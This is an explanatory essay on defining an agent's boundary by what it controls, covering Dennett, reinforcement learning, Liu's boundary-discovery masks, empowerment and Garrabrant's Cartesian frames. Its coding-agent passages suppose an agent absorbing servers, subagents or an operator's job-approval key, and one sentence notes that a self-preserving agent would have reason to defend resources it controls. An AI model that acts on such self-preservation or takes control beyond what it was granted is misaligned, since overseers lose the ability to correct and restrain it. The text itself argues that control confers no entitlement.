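# Defining an agent by what it controls, and how its boundary grows with its power

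## What it means to define an agent by what it controls

An agent is something that acts, such as a person, an animal, a company, a robot, or a computer program that chooses actions to pursue a goal. Anyone who studies an agent, or holds it responsible for something, has to decide what is part of the agent and what is part of its environment, the rest of the world. The line between the two is the agent's boundary. The skin seems an obvious boundary for a person, but a program that runs on several computers and sends instructions to other programs has no similarly obvious one.

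One proposal is to treat everything an agent controls as part of that agent, making up its control-defined self. When the agent gains control of a tool, a resource or even another agent in its environment, that thing becomes part of the self, a process called absorption. It can drop out again if the agent loses control of it. The idea is older than computing, and its early versions concern people.

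### The self in James and Dennett

The psychologist William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), wrote that in the widest sense a man's self is "the sum total of all that he CAN call his". He listed body and mind, clothes and house, wife and children, ancestors and friends, reputation, lands, yacht and bank account. He counted these things as part of the self because their owner feels triumphant when they prosper and cast down when they dwindle, much as he does over his own body. James thought that people who lose possessions are distressed partly because they must now go without them and partly because they feel that they themselves have shrunk.

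James lets the boundary of the self move, but he draws it by a person's emotions rather than by what the person controls. The self can include his ancestors, whom he can't control, and his reputation, which depends on other people. In *Varieties of the extended self* (2020), a survey of such theories, Richard Heersmink objects that merely causing emotions in someone makes an object an influence on him, not a part of him. To show that it is a part of him, James would have had to show that the object and the emotion affect each other.

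The philosopher Daniel Dennett defined the self by control, where James had used feeling. In *Elbow Room* (1984), a book on free will, he identified the self, roughly, with the parts that a person controls directly. Five years later, in *The Origins of Selves*, Dennett (1989) offered the slogan "You are what you control and care for." He was describing a minimal self, which even a lobster has. This self is an organisation that tends to mark off a portion of the world, control it and preserve it, rather than any particular organ. When a hermit crab moves into another creature's discarded shell, on Dennett's account the shell is inside the crab's boundary just as much as a snail's home-grown shell is inside the snail's. People's boundaries sometimes expand in the same way, as when a keen motorist says that he is cornering badly because his tires are bald. They can also shrink, as when someone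 disowns words that came out of his own mouth. Dennett pointed out that a person who makes himself small enough can treat almost everything as external to him.

Dennett's slogan has two conditions, control and care, and something can meet one without the other. A person can control a borrowed hammer for an afternoon without caring for it, or care a great deal for a paralysed leg they can't move. Defining the self by control alone is easier to apply to machines, since an engineer can test what a program is able to bring about without first settling whether it cares about anything. But this definition also includes things that Dennett's slogan would exclude, such as a computer that a program uses for an hour and abandons.

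An earlier story of Dennett's suggests that the part an agent controls need not be close by. *What Am I?*, a book chapter by the philosopher Jenann Ismael, retells the story. Scientists put the narrator's brain in a vat in a laboratory, link it by radio to his body, and send the body down to a sunken submarine. He sees and moves as he always did. Then radiation destroys the body, and he wakes up a year later in control of a new one. He has survived the loss of nearly everything he controlled, but the story doesn't settle where he is. He places himself first with the body and later, with little conviction, in the vat, although he knows where every brain and body is. Ismael adds that Dennett regards the self as a fiction that serves a purpose in everyday talk. On that view, the control criterion is a rule for sorting things, and it can be judged by how useful the sorting is.

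### The boundary in reinforcement learning

Computer scientists needed such a rule for practical reasons. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and its designers have to write down what the program chooses and what merely happens to it. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their textbook on the subject, describe the exchange as a series of time steps. At step *t* the agent receives a description of the current state, *S*ₜ, and picks an action, *A*ₜ. One step later it receives a reward, which is just a number, and a new state. A single function captures everything the environment contributes:

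p(s′, r | s, a) = Pr{ Sₜ = s′, Rₜ = r | Sₜ₋₁ = s, Aₜ₋₁ = a }

The function *p* gives the probability that state *s′* and reward *r* follow when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. The agent chooses *a* but not *p*.

It follows that whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment, so a robot's own motors, linkages and sensors usually fall outside the agent. In the textbook's example of a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down, the actions are the voltages applied to the motors at each joint. The agent can select any permitted voltage, but it cannot select the angle of the elbow in the same way, because the angle also depends on how the arm was already moving, what it is carrying and how worn the gears are. The agent has to learn these regularities as it would learn the layout of a room, so the motor belongs to the environment even though only the agent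 uses it. Sutton and Barto treat a person's muscles and skeleton the same way. They also place the reward outside the agent, wherever in the machine it is computed, because the reward defines the task and an agent that could set it at will would have no task left.

An agent's boundary is the limit of its absolute control. Knowing how something works does not move the boundary. For example, someone can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

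The boundary between agent and environment shifts with the task. In another of the textbook's examples, a learning program runs a vat of bacteria by setting target temperatures and stirring rates, and simpler controllers work the heaters to reach those targets. Those controllers are part of the learning program's environment. In an exercise about driving, readers consider whether the agent ends at the pedals and steering wheel, farther out where the tires meet the road, farther in where the brain meets the muscles, or at the decision where to drive. They also consider whether there is a fundamental reason to prefer one answer or the choice is free. Reading the code does not always reveal the boundary. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) observes that a simple learning program written as one long run of instructions may contain no clear division between lines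 that are the agent and lines that are its environment.

Comparing the robot arm with Dennett's hermit crab reveals a dilemma in defining an agent by what it controls. If control has to be absolute, the self is tiny and stays that way. Fitting the robot with a second arm gives the agent more voltages to choose from, but the new arm remains outside the agent, like the first. The philosopher Andy Clark extends this argument in *Messy Minds*, a set of lecture slides. Some critics exclude tools and bodily processes from the mind because, they say, the brain always has the final say. Clark applies their test inside the head. If only the frontal lobes have the final say, the thinking agent shrinks to the frontal lobes, and if no single part has it, the agent disappears. Dennett makes a similar point about animals, which control their motor nerves more directly than their limbs. He thinks it plainly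 wrong to exclude the limbs for that reason.

If we relax the standard so that any effect counts, the motorist's self includes the driver behind him who has to brake, the garage that depends on his repairs and the air that his engine warms, and it no longer has a boundary. Clark also reports this worry, under the name "bloat".

The definition can avoid this problem by requiring control that is dependable but not absolute, and some evidence suggests that skilled agents work this way. Clark (2007), in *Soft selves and ecological control*, describes a kind of top-level control that leaves most of the detail to the parts below it, as walking leaves much to the springiness of muscles and tendons. Honda's humanoid robot ASIMO instead managed every joint angle. According to figures in Clark's slides, it used 3.2 units of energy to carry a unit of weight a unit of distance, while a typical human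 uses 0.2. The comparison shows that controlling a body takes more energy when every detail is dictated. It does not settle where the agent ends, because someone could accept that tendons do half the work of walking and still follow Sutton and Barto in counting them as part of the environment.

### Control, influence, authority and ownership

An agent controls an outcome if it can both bring it about and prevent it, whatever the rest of the world does within stated limits. An arsonist can make a forest burn, but he does not control whether it burns if he cannot stop lightning from igniting it. A driver controls her speed within limits that include working brakes and a road that is not covered in ice. Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, provides a rough measure of how much there is to control by borrowing the engineering concept of degrees of freedom, the number of different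 ways in which a thing can vary. A robot arm's degrees of freedom, for example, depend on its joints. By this measure, a self grows when its agent can control more degrees of freedom.

Influence is wider. It covers any causal effect of an agent's actions on something, however weak or unintended. Authority is permission to decide, granted by someone entitled to grant it. Ownership is legal title. (Psychologists also speak of a *sense* of ownership: Heersmink describes the case in which someone else moves a person's arm, and she feels the movement as happening to her without feeling that she is its author.)

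A stolen rental car shows the difference between owning, having authority over, controlling and influencing something. The rental company owns the car. The customer who signed the contract has authority to drive it until Sunday. The thief controls it, because he can make it turn left or keep it from turning left. A truck driver who brakes in front of him influences its speed. If an agent is defined by what it controls, the car is now part of the thief's self, regardless of the company's title or the customer's contract.

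The main rival way to draw a boundary uses information rather than control. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside. The usual example is a cell's membrane. Someone who knew the membrane's complete state could learn nothing more about the interior from the state of the surrounding fluid. Researchers disagree about whether such blankets exist in nature or depend on the modeller's choice of variables. *When is an action caused from within?* (2019) offers another alternative, based on a study of small simulated creatures whose parts the researchers had fixed in advance. It concedes that researchers can't always fix an agent's borders beforehand, and suggests that a true agent is an open physical system that sets and maintains its own causal borders and whose actions originate within them.

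### A coding agent with a shell, a server and subagents

These criteria give different results for an ordinary piece of software. Consider a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and run other programs, which gains abilities in stages and keeps the earlier ones. At first it can only produce text, which a person uses or ignores. Then its operator gives it a shell, through which it can run commands on a computer. Later it rents a server from a cloud provider, paying from the operator's account. Finally it directs subagents, other AI agents that each do part of its task.

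| Step | What the agent now controls | What stays outside its control |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The text it produces | Whether anyone uses the text |
| A shell | The files it may edit; the programs it starts and stops | The permissions on its account; the operator's power to end the session |
| A rented server | Which software runs there, which data it holds, who may log in | The hardware and electricity; the budget; the provider's power to cancel |
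| Subagents | Which tasks they receive, with which files and tools; when they stop | How well they do the work; what they read elsewhere |

By the absolute standard, the agent barely grows between the first row and the last, because it still chooses only text, and everything else is a consequence that may fail to follow. By the standard of dependable control, it does grow, within the limits listed in the last column, but it shrinks again as soon as the operator withdraws the server password. A Markov blanket gives a third result. The text that goes into and out of the language model already forms a blanket around it, because anyone with a full record of that text would learn nothing more about the model's inner workings by inspecting the server's disk. The server therefore lies outside the blanket, however firmly the agent controls it.

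The example also shows two gaps in the definition. The first is that the definition needs a starting point, something that does the controlling. Here that is the language model, but the model normally cannot change its own numerical weights, so a strict control test would exclude them from the agent even though they make the model what it is. The test works better as a rule for adding to a core that has already been chosen, with the agent consisting of that core and whatever it controls. Clark's regress into the frontal lobes shows that the choice of core may itself be open to dispute.

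The other gap is that control applies to outcomes, whereas this definition treats a self as a collection of things. The coding agent may control *whether* a subagent finishes a task, since it can restart a failed one or stop a running one, but have little control over *how* the subagent does the work. The subagent is then best described as inside the boundary for some outcomes and outside it for others, because a plain yes or no would leave out which outcomes the agent controls.

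### Growth, the wish to grow and the right to keep

People who discuss agents that expand with their power tend to conflate three claims. The weakest is that, if an agent is defined by what it controls, its self grows when it gains control of something new. This is true by definition, so it applies even to a coding agent whose operator gives it a server that it never requested and never uses.

The claim that an agent *wants* to grow is about its motives and needs separate evidence. James made two separate claims about humans, that possessions become parts of the self and that people have an instinctive impulse to collect property. The definition doesn't imply that a coding agent has such an impulse. The agent may rent a server because a job needs one and give it up when the job is done. But if an agent aims to preserve itself and draws its own boundary by what it controls, it has a reason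 to defend the server as it would defend its own code. Whether either condition holds depends on the particular agent.

The strongest claim is that an agent is entitled to what it has absorbed. In Heersmink's version, which is about people, if outside resources really are parts of a person's self, they acquire the same moral status as the biological parts, and others ought not to interfere with them. This argument extends the moral status a person already has to their things, so it cannot give moral status to an agent that had none. Control alone cannot extend that status either, since a rental company does not wrong a thief by taking back the car he stole. Control brings responsibility much more readily than entitlement. If the thief hits a pedestrian, he is responsible for it even though he has no right to the car.

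## A learning agent that finds out what its actions affect

An operator who gives a coding agent a server knows what the agent has gained, but a learning agent usually has no list of what it can affect. It acts, receives a stream of sensor readings, and has to learn from experience which readings its actions affect. Animals face the same problem, as do robots that learn to recognize their own bodies. In *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing*, Wilkins and Stathis link the ability to tell self-caused sensations from all others to accurate movement, planning and the sense of agency, and observe that AI research rarely makes the distinction explicit.

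Liu (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, presents a method called Interventional Boundary Discovery. The agent experiments on itself to produce a mask, a list that marks each reading 1 if the agent's actions affect it and 0 if they don't. Liu intends the mask to improve learning by letting the agent ignore irrelevant readings. But someone who defines an agent by what it controls might well take the mask to show which readings belong to the agent's self.

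### Readings that only seem to respond

Suppose a factory schedule starts a robot arm and a conveyor belt at the same moment every morning. The belt's speed then rises and falls with the arm's commands, although the arm does not affect the belt. A program that only watched the two would link them however long it watched, because the schedule would keep them in step. In Liu's terms, the belt's speed is a distractor, a reading that the agent's actions do not affect. The schedule is a confounder, a common cause of two things that do not cause each other.

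The agent can break the link by choosing its commands at random. The schedule then no longer determines when the arm moves, and if the belt runs just as before, the arm does not affect it. Researchers who study causation write do(*a* = *u*) for setting an action *a* to the value *u* regardless of what would normally have determined it. Liu uses this notation to define the agent's sphere of influence. A reading *o* belongs to it if, for at least one action, one value *u* and one delay of *h* steps,

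P( oₜ₊ₕ | do(aₜ = u) ) ≠ P( oₜ₊ₕ )

In words, forcing the action changes how likely the different values of the reading are *h* steps later.

### From random actions to a mask

The agent first records 80 trials of 200 steps each while it moves in a simple default way that combines wave-like commands, small corrections for its current state and some noise. It then records 80 more trials in which it draws every action at random. Collecting and analysing these 32,000 steps takes about three minutes on an ordinary processor, and the agent needs no training beforehand.

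For each trial, the algorithm reduces each reading to its mean absolute change over 1 step, over 5 steps and over 10 steps. A reading that goes 2, 5, 4, 4 changes by 3, 1 and 0, so its mean 1-step change is about 1.3. The longer windows are meant to catch effects that take time to build up. Welch's t-test, a standard statistical test, then compares the 80 default values with the 80 random ones. It yields a p-value, the probability that a difference at least this large would arise by chance if the change in behaviour had no effect on the reading.

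Running many such tests produces false alarms. A simulated walker with 24 genuine readings and 100 distractors requires 372 tests, 300 of them on distractors. If each test on a distractor had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, there would be about 15 false alarms. The algorithm applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which is meant to keep false alarms to no more than 5 percent of the accepted results on average. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the *k*th with 0.05 × *k*/372, finds the last one that falls below its limit, and accepts that one and all the smaller ones. A reading that passes in any of the three windows gets a 1, and the learner trains only on those readings.

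### How well the mask works

Liu tested the method on six movement tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated bodies, and added 6, 50 or 100 distractors, for twelve settings in all. Many of the distractors had the same scale, spread and rhythm as genuine readings. Liu trained the same learning algorithm five times in each setting with each way of choosing readings.

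Liu compared the mask with four other methods. The first kept every reading, the second kept the readings that shared the most information with the actions, and the third ranked readings by a measure of variance. The fourth and most sophisticated trained small models to predict each reading and kept those that the models predicted better when given the action. Liu supplied the number of genuine readings to the last three methods, whereas his own method had to infer it. The standard for comparison was the oracle, a learner that received only the genuine readings. The table gives average scores, out of a maximum of 1,000, for half of the settings.

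| Task and number of distractors | All readings | Shared information | Prediction models | Liu's mask | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, 50 | 902 | 129 | 220 | 792 | 785 |
| Two-legged walker, 100 | 414 | 87 | 81 | 842 | 785 |
| Running cheetah, 100 | 63 | 33 | 62 | 436 | 472 |
| Reaching arm, 50 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 929 | 925 |
| Spinning finger, 50 | 365 | 1 | 4 | 587 | 775 |
| One-legged hopper, 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

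In 11 of the 12 settings, the mask's average score came within one standard deviation of the oracle's. The exception was the finger, which has to spin a hinged object. The mask probably wasn't the cause, because it included every genuine reading and few distractors. The gap was 188 points, but scores on this task varied by about 180 points from run to run, so with only five runs the gap may be partly luck. The hopper is among the 11 only because the oracle failed too. The learner never discovered how to hop, a problem that no choice of readings could fix.

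For the walker with 50 distractors, keeping all the inputs worked better than using the mask, which missed three or four of the 24 genuine readings. A learner can apparently cope with about two distractors per genuine reading, but in these tasks it broke down once the ratio passed roughly three to one.

Most of these distractors only resembled genuine readings. Liu tested the conveyor-belt problem separately, with a hidden process that drove both the agent's default actions and 12 extra readings. On the walker, selection by shared information accepted an average of 11.8 of the 12, and the mask accepted 0.2. This is the best evidence for randomizing the actions, because it isolates the error that randomizing should prevent. Across these trials, false alarms made up 8.7 percent of the accepted readings, which is more than the correction for many tests should allow in theory, probably because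 the readings depend on one another. A stricter correction removed the false alarms but missed a few more genuine readings.

### A new actuator and a longer horizon

An invented example shows how the mask changes when an agent gains power. A robot in a room has six readings: its wheel speed, its position, and the temperatures of a heating element, the room's air, a pan of water and the outdoors. At first its only actuator is a wheel motor, which changes the wheel speed after one step and the robot's position after two. Then its owner connects it to the heater's switch. Switching the heater changes the element's temperature after one step, the air's after four and the water's after nine. The masks below list the six readings in that order.

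| Actuators | Within 1 step | Within 5 steps | Within 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel motor | 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 0 0 |
| Wheel motor and heater switch | 1 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 1 0 |

Within ten steps, the switch widens the mask from two readings to five. Liu also describes a variant that randomizes one action at a time, which would show that the three new readings respond to the switch, not the wheel. The method assumes that causes and effects stay the same while it runs, so a mask made before the owner connected the heater would still mark only two readings until the agent repeated the experiment.

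The mask also widens from left to right, and here the robot has gained nothing. It has the same wheel and the same switch in all three columns, and only the time allowed for an effect to arrive differs. If the mask marked the boundary of the self, the robot with a heater would consist of two, four or five readings depending on a number that the experimenter picked. With a long enough horizon and a sensitive enough thermometer, heat leaking through the wall would earn the outdoor reading a 1 as well. (The example follows Liu's definition. In the actual procedure the horizon matters less sharply, because the random actions continue for 200 steps and their delayed effects can show up in one-step changes too.)

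### A mask of influence

The leaking heat shows the problem with treating the mask as a self. Liu's definition requires only that an action change the probabilities of a reading. That is influence, which is much easier to have than control. In one experiment, Liu built six readings that mixed an effect of the agent's actions, with weight α, and an outside process, with weight 1 − α. The method correctly ignored them at α = 0, but by about α = 0.05 it reliably gave all six a 1, even though the outside process had 95 percent of the weight. This sensitivity is useful for a learner, but using the mask as a boundary would put many things inside the agent that are mostly determined by outside processes.

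An agent can also have a strong effect on something without controlling it. A robot that shakes a cup of dice has a large effect on the numbers they show, and the mask would give those numbers a 1, but the robot can't make a six come up or prevent one.

A 0 doesn't rule out control either. A heater might keep a room two degrees warmer while the temperature wobbles from minute to minute just as much as before. The standard test measures only the size of changes, so it would tend to miss this. Liu added six readings of this kind to three of the tasks, and the standard test detected between 0 and 7 percent of them. When he added a second test, which compares average levels, the method detected them all.

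The agent also has to know what its actions are and have a list of readings before it can begin. The mask only sorts those readings, so it cannot include anything the agent does not sense. It serves a different purpose from Sutton and Barto's rule, which leaves a robot's joint angles in the environment, while the mask gives them a 1.

### Empowerment, or how much an agent can affect

A mask has no way to show that a lamp which obeys its switch is different from one that almost never does. Empowerment is a measure of how much an agent can affect, and it does register the difference. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, introduced it in 2005 by treating the world as a communication channel. The agent sends a message by acting and receives it, perhaps garbled, through its own sensors. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

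E = max I( Aⁿ ; Sₜ₊ₙ )

Here *A*ⁿ is a sequence of *n* actions starting at time *t*, and *S* is the sensor reading *n* steps later. The mutual information *I* is how many bits of information the reading gives about which sequence the agent chose. The maximum is over all probability distributions the agent could use to choose a sequence, so empowerment describes what the agent could do, regardless of what it actually does.

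If the agent can reach each of *N* outcomes reliably and tell them apart, the formula reduces to log₂ *N*. Two outcomes give 1 bit, and sixteen give 4 bits. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same reading has zero empowerment. Noise also lowers empowerment. Suppose that a switch sets a lamp as the agent wants 5 percent of the time and that a coin flip sets it otherwise. The lamp then matches the agent's choice 52.5 percent of the time, and the agent's empowerment is about 0.002 bits, compared with 1 bit for a reliable switch.

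An agent with more bits doesn't necessarily have a wider boundary, because the total doesn't show where its options lie. Four bits might come from sixteen postures of a robot's own arm or from sixteen settings of a crane across town. A large total also doesn't guarantee control of any particular thing. A hundred lamps that each do the opposite of the agent's command a quarter of the time contribute about 0.19 bits each, or about 19 bits in total. That is more than the 4 bits from four lamps that always respond correctly, yet the agent can't rely on any one of the hundred.

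The total also depends on the horizon, as the mask does. Klyubin and colleagues consider an agent on an endless grid that can stay put or move one square at each step. It can reach 5 squares in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five, so its empowerment rises from 2.3 to 3.7 to 5.9 bits even though its body stays the same. They then add a box that the agent can push. Near the box, five-step empowerment rises to as much as 7.8 bits, because the agent can now choose where the box ends up as well as its own position. If the agent's sensor doesn't report the box's position, five-step empowerment is 5.9 bits everywhere. The agent can still push the box, but the measure leaves out effects that the agent can't perceive.

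This omission is deliberate. In a companion paper, *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv point out that a neurosurgeon may notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, while the patient never learns this because he doesn't perceive the result. They define what an agent does by what it perceives, so they don't have to describe the world from outside. The calculation therefore starts with a given set of sensors and actuators, and whoever chooses that set has already drawn a boundary around the agent.

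Klyubin and his colleagues also proposed empowerment as a drive. If an agent does not know what to do, a good rule of thumb is to keep its options open. An agent built on this rule would be motivated to acquire more ways to act, but its body would not always grow. They note that if sensors take resources to maintain and an agent lives in complete darkness, selection for empowerment would favour losing its eyes.

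### Affecting and being affected

An agent's observations can also change its actions, a capacity that Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) call plasticity in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*. They measure plasticity and empowerment with versions of directed information, which sums over time steps how much one sequence's past helps to predict the next item in another, beyond what can be predicted from the second sequence's own past. Information flowing from actions to observations counts as empowerment, and information flowing the other way counts as plasticity.

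Their first result is that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and its empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. In a poker game between Alice and Bob, Alice's actions are Bob's observations, so her power to affect what he does equals his capacity to respond to her. Agent and environment are the same kind of mathematical object, and swapping the labels "action" and "observation" turns one into the other. The equations therefore don't determine which side is the agent or where the boundary between them should be.

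The second result concerns the trade-off between the two capacities. The information that actions and observations share over a given stretch of time is the sum of what flows one way and what flows the other. That sum cannot exceed what the sequences are able to carry, so

E + P ≤ m

where *E* is empowerment, *P* is plasticity, and *m* depends on the length of the stretch and on how many different actions and observations are possible. With two possible actions and two possible observations, *m* is about one bit per step. Abel and colleagues prove that the limit is tight, which means that some agents reach it, and that an agent which reaches it with one capacity alone has none of the other.

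They illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the first room the lever does nothing and a coin flip sets the light. The lever works more often in each successive room, until in the last one the mouse fully controls the light. There the light is part of the mouse's control-defined self, so the mouse can no longer learn anything about the coin by looking at the light.

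The theorem limits only the sum of the two capacities, so an agent far below the limit can raise both, and a powerful agent does not necessarily learn badly. The limit applies only when both capacities are measured over the same period, so an agent can learn in one period and act on what it learned in the next. Under the definition of plasticity, every agent in a fully deterministic environment has zero plasticity, because nothing could have turned out differently. This includes a program that gradually learns its way through a fixed maze, although the authors suggest that a version of the definition based on the agent's memory could avoid this odd result.

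### When an observation becomes an action

Liu, Klyubin and Abel all keep the lists of actions and observations fixed while they measure what passes between them. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the distinction between agent and environment can change as the agent's control and understanding of its environment grow. Sutton and Barto's robot arm can illustrate this. At first the arm's program chooses voltages and observes the angle of the elbow. Once it has learned which voltages produce which angles, it can plan with "bend the elbow to 90 degrees" as a single step, so the angle has in effect moved from the list of observations to the list of actions. In Gupta's proposal, unlike Sutton and Barto's rule, understanding helps move the boundary, presumably because an agent that understands its elbow can put it where it wants.

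This comes closer to absorption than a mask or a number of bits does. It applies to particular things, and it can be reversed if the gears wear and the elbow starts to slip. It still needs a standard for how dependable an outcome must be before it counts as an action. An elbow that reaches the chosen angle 99 times out of 100 in an empty workshop would seem to qualify. But if someone leans on the arm, the elbow may stop at 70 degrees every time it gets the same command, and a success rate measured in the empty workshop doesn't predict that.

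## Control as the power both to ensure an outcome and to prevent it

A stricter test of control than a success rate is whether the agent has an option that works no matter what the rest of the world does. Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the theory of AI safety, presented a mathematical version of this test in a 2020 talk titled *Cartesian Frames*, using a table instead of sensors and success rates.

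### Options, environments and worlds

Each row of the table stands for an option the agent could choose, and each column for a way the environment could be. The environment includes other people's decisions as well as things like the weather. The entry where a row and column meet is the world that results, described in as much detail as the problem needs. Garrabrant writes *A* for the set of rows, *E* for the set of columns, *W* for the set of possible worlds, and *a* · *e* for the world that results from option *a* in environment *e*. A Cartesian frame C is the triple (*A*, *E*, ·).

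An outcome, such as "the lamp is on", corresponds to the set *S* of worlds in which it happens. The agent can ensure *S* if at least one row contains only worlds in *S*, and it can prevent *S* if at least one row contains none. It controls *S* if it can do both. In symbols, the two conditions are:

S is ensurable: ∃a ∈ A, ∀e ∈ E, a · e ∈ S

S is preventable: ∃a ∈ A, ∀e ∈ E, a · e ∉ S

The symbols ∃*a* ∀*e* mean that there is an option *a* that meets the condition in every environment *e*. Their order matters because the agent has to find a single row that works in all the columns.

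Sutton and Barto's robot arm chooses only voltages, but Garrabrant's definition also covers the later effects of a choice. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the first of a series of posts, he points out that this makes it less important to settle whether a speaker's output is the way she moves her mouth or the words she says. She controls each if she can both bring it about and prevent it. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) relates the rows to Richard Jeffrey's definition of an act as a proposition "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". To control a proposition, the agent must also be able to make it false.

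The definition assumes that the agent can choose freely among its rows. Rohin Shah, who summarized the framework in the *Alignment Newsletter*, applies it to the atmosphere, which "chooses" whether to trap sunlight. He picked this example because the definitions work on the atmosphere even though nobody should model it as an agent. The definitions therefore can't be used to find the agents in a physical system.

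### A job that needs permission

Suppose a coding agent can submit a job to a server or wait, and a human operator can allow or block jobs. The agent chooses without knowing the operator's decision.

| | Operator allows | Operator blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent submits | Job runs | Job refused |
| Agent waits | Idle, with permission | Idle, without permission |

The agent can prevent "the job runs" by waiting, because the job doesn't run in either world in the bottom row. It can't ensure that the job runs, because the operator can refuse the job after the agent submits it. The agent therefore doesn't control whether the job runs. Neither does the operator, who can block the job but can't make the agent submit it.

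The four worlds form 16 sets, and the agent controls only two of them, "the agent submits" and "the agent waits". If it learns the operator's decision before choosing, it gains two more rows, "submit only if allowed" and "submit only if blocked". It then controls four sets, including "the agent submits exactly when it has permission". Defined by what it controls, the agent is now larger, although the job itself is still outside it.

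Moving the operator's choice into the agent's options gives the enlarged agent four rows. Only one column remains, because the operator was the whole environment in this example.

| Option of the enlarged agent | Result |
|---|---|
| Submit and allow | Job runs |
| Submit and block | Job refused |
| Wait and allow | Idle, with permission |
| Wait and block | Idle, without permission |

Choosing the first row ensures that the job runs and choosing any other row prevents it, so the enlarged agent controls whether the job runs. It also controls 13 of the other 15 sets of worlds. The exceptions are the set of all four worlds, which it can't prevent, and the empty set, which it can't ensure. Similarly, any agent that has absorbed its whole environment and can choose among all the worlds that remain possible controls everything that can vary.

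An agent like this can observe only what could not have been otherwise. In Garrabrant's framework, an agent observes an outcome if it can make its behaviour depend in every possible way on whether the outcome happens. For any two options, it must have a third that gives the same result as the first if the outcome happens and the same result as the second if it doesn't. If the agent controls whether the job runs, then to observe this as well it would need an option that carries out the policy "if the job runs, do what stops it, and if it doesn't, do what makes it run". No option can do that. Garrabrant proves that no agent can both control and observe the same outcome, as long as the table has at least one column. This result is similar to the trade-off that Abel and colleagues found between empowerment and plasticity, but it is all-or-nothing.

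### Moving a choice across the boundary

Garrabrant and colleagues call the operation that enlarged the agent internalizing. It begins by sorting the columns into groups according to the choice that is about to move. If the server can also fail, for example, the environment has four columns: allowed and working, allowed and down, blocked and working, blocked and down. Sorting them by the operator's decision gives two groups of two. The agent now chooses a group as well as its original option, and the environment chooses only within the group. In symbols,

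Internal(C) = (F × A, E/F, ⋆), where (f, a) ⋆ q = a · q(f)

Here *F* is the set of groups and *f* is the group the agent chooses. *E*/*F* is the set of all plans *q* that specify one column from each group, so each plan fixes the environment's response to any group the agent picks. In this version of the example, the server may be down, so the agent gains control of the job only when it internalizes both the operator's decision and the state of the server.

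Externalizing moves a choice out of the agent. In an example of Shah's, Alice decides whether to cook or eat out, and then picks a recipe or a restaurant. If we externalize the first decision, the remaining agent is the part of Alice that picks a recipe if something else has chosen cooking, or a restaurant if it has chosen eating out. Internalizing the decision again restores the whole of Alice.

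Externalizing a choice and then internalizing it doesn't always restore the original agent. Whether it is raining already belongs to Alice's environment, so externalizing it changes nothing. Internalizing it afterwards produces an "Alice" who controls the rain. The real Alice has no more power over the weather than before. We have only changed which choices the table assigns to the agent.

Moving the operator's decision can be read in the same two ways. The operator might give the coding agent the key that approves jobs, so that it can run a job at any time. Or someone might count the coding agent and the operator as a single agent, which controls the job even though the coding agent alone still doesn't. Only the first is absorption by the coding agent, but the enlarged table is the same in both cases, so showing that the operator handed over the key requires evidence from outside the table.

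A frame divides choices, whereas a boundary in the everyday sense divides objects. Garrabrant notes in a later post, *Boundaries vs Frames*, that one can recast every boundary as a frame but not every frame as a boundary. On a rented server, for example, the agent decides which software runs and the provider decides whether the machine has power. A boundary that puts the whole server inside or outside the agent misassigns one of these decisions, but a frame can assign the decision about software to the agent and the decision about power to the environment.

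### Two agents as a team

The tensor product, written C ⊗ D, combines the tables of two agents into one table for a team. The team's options are all the pairs (*a*, *b*) that take one option from each member. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames*, another post in the series, gives the example of an AI supervisor that takes over a mining robot and a drilling robot and directs both at once.

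The columns take more work, because each member was part of the other's environment. A column for the team consists of two rules. One rule, *h*, gives the column that the first agent faces for each option *b* of the second, and the other, *g*, gives the column that the second agent faces for each option *a* of the first. Both tables must then lead to the same world:

a · h(b) = b ⋆ g(a)

In the post's example, Jack, Kate and Luke vote on whether to have a party, and each world records who voted in favour. Under majority rule, neither Jack nor Kate alone controls whether the party happens, since the other two voters can outvote either of them. Together they can ensure it by both voting in favour and prevent it by both voting against. Of the 256 ways to pair a rule for Jack's table with a rule for Kate's, only two satisfy the equation. Those two are Luke's possible votes, which are all that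 should remain outside a team of Jack and Kate.

The result depends on how much detail the worlds contain. If the worlds record only whether the party happens, Jack's and Kate's tables no longer show which voting system is in use. The tables fit majority rule, but also a system in which a coin flip may make one voter a dictator. The tensor product includes every column that fits, so the team's table now has a column in which Luke vetoes the party single-handedly and another in which he imposes it. Jack and Kate therefore no longer control whether the party happens, although the real vote has not changed.

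The members must also control different things. If two subagents each fully controlled the same file, the team could choose to have one keep it and the other delete it. No world fits both choices, so the team's table has no columns. The team then "controls" every outcome only because there is no environment in which its choice could fail.

### When control grows

Several changes to a table are certain not to reduce what the agent controls.

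| Change | Why the agent keeps its control |
|---|---|
| The agent gains options and the columns stay the same | The rows that ensured or prevented each outcome are still there |
| Some columns drop out | A row that worked in every column works in those that remain |
| The agent internalizes part of its environment | Each row splits into shorter rows, which work wherever the whole row did |
| The agent joins a team whose members don't overlap | The team can have it act as it would have acted alone |
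| A supervisor chooses which of two agents will act | The supervisor can pick whichever agent had the right option |

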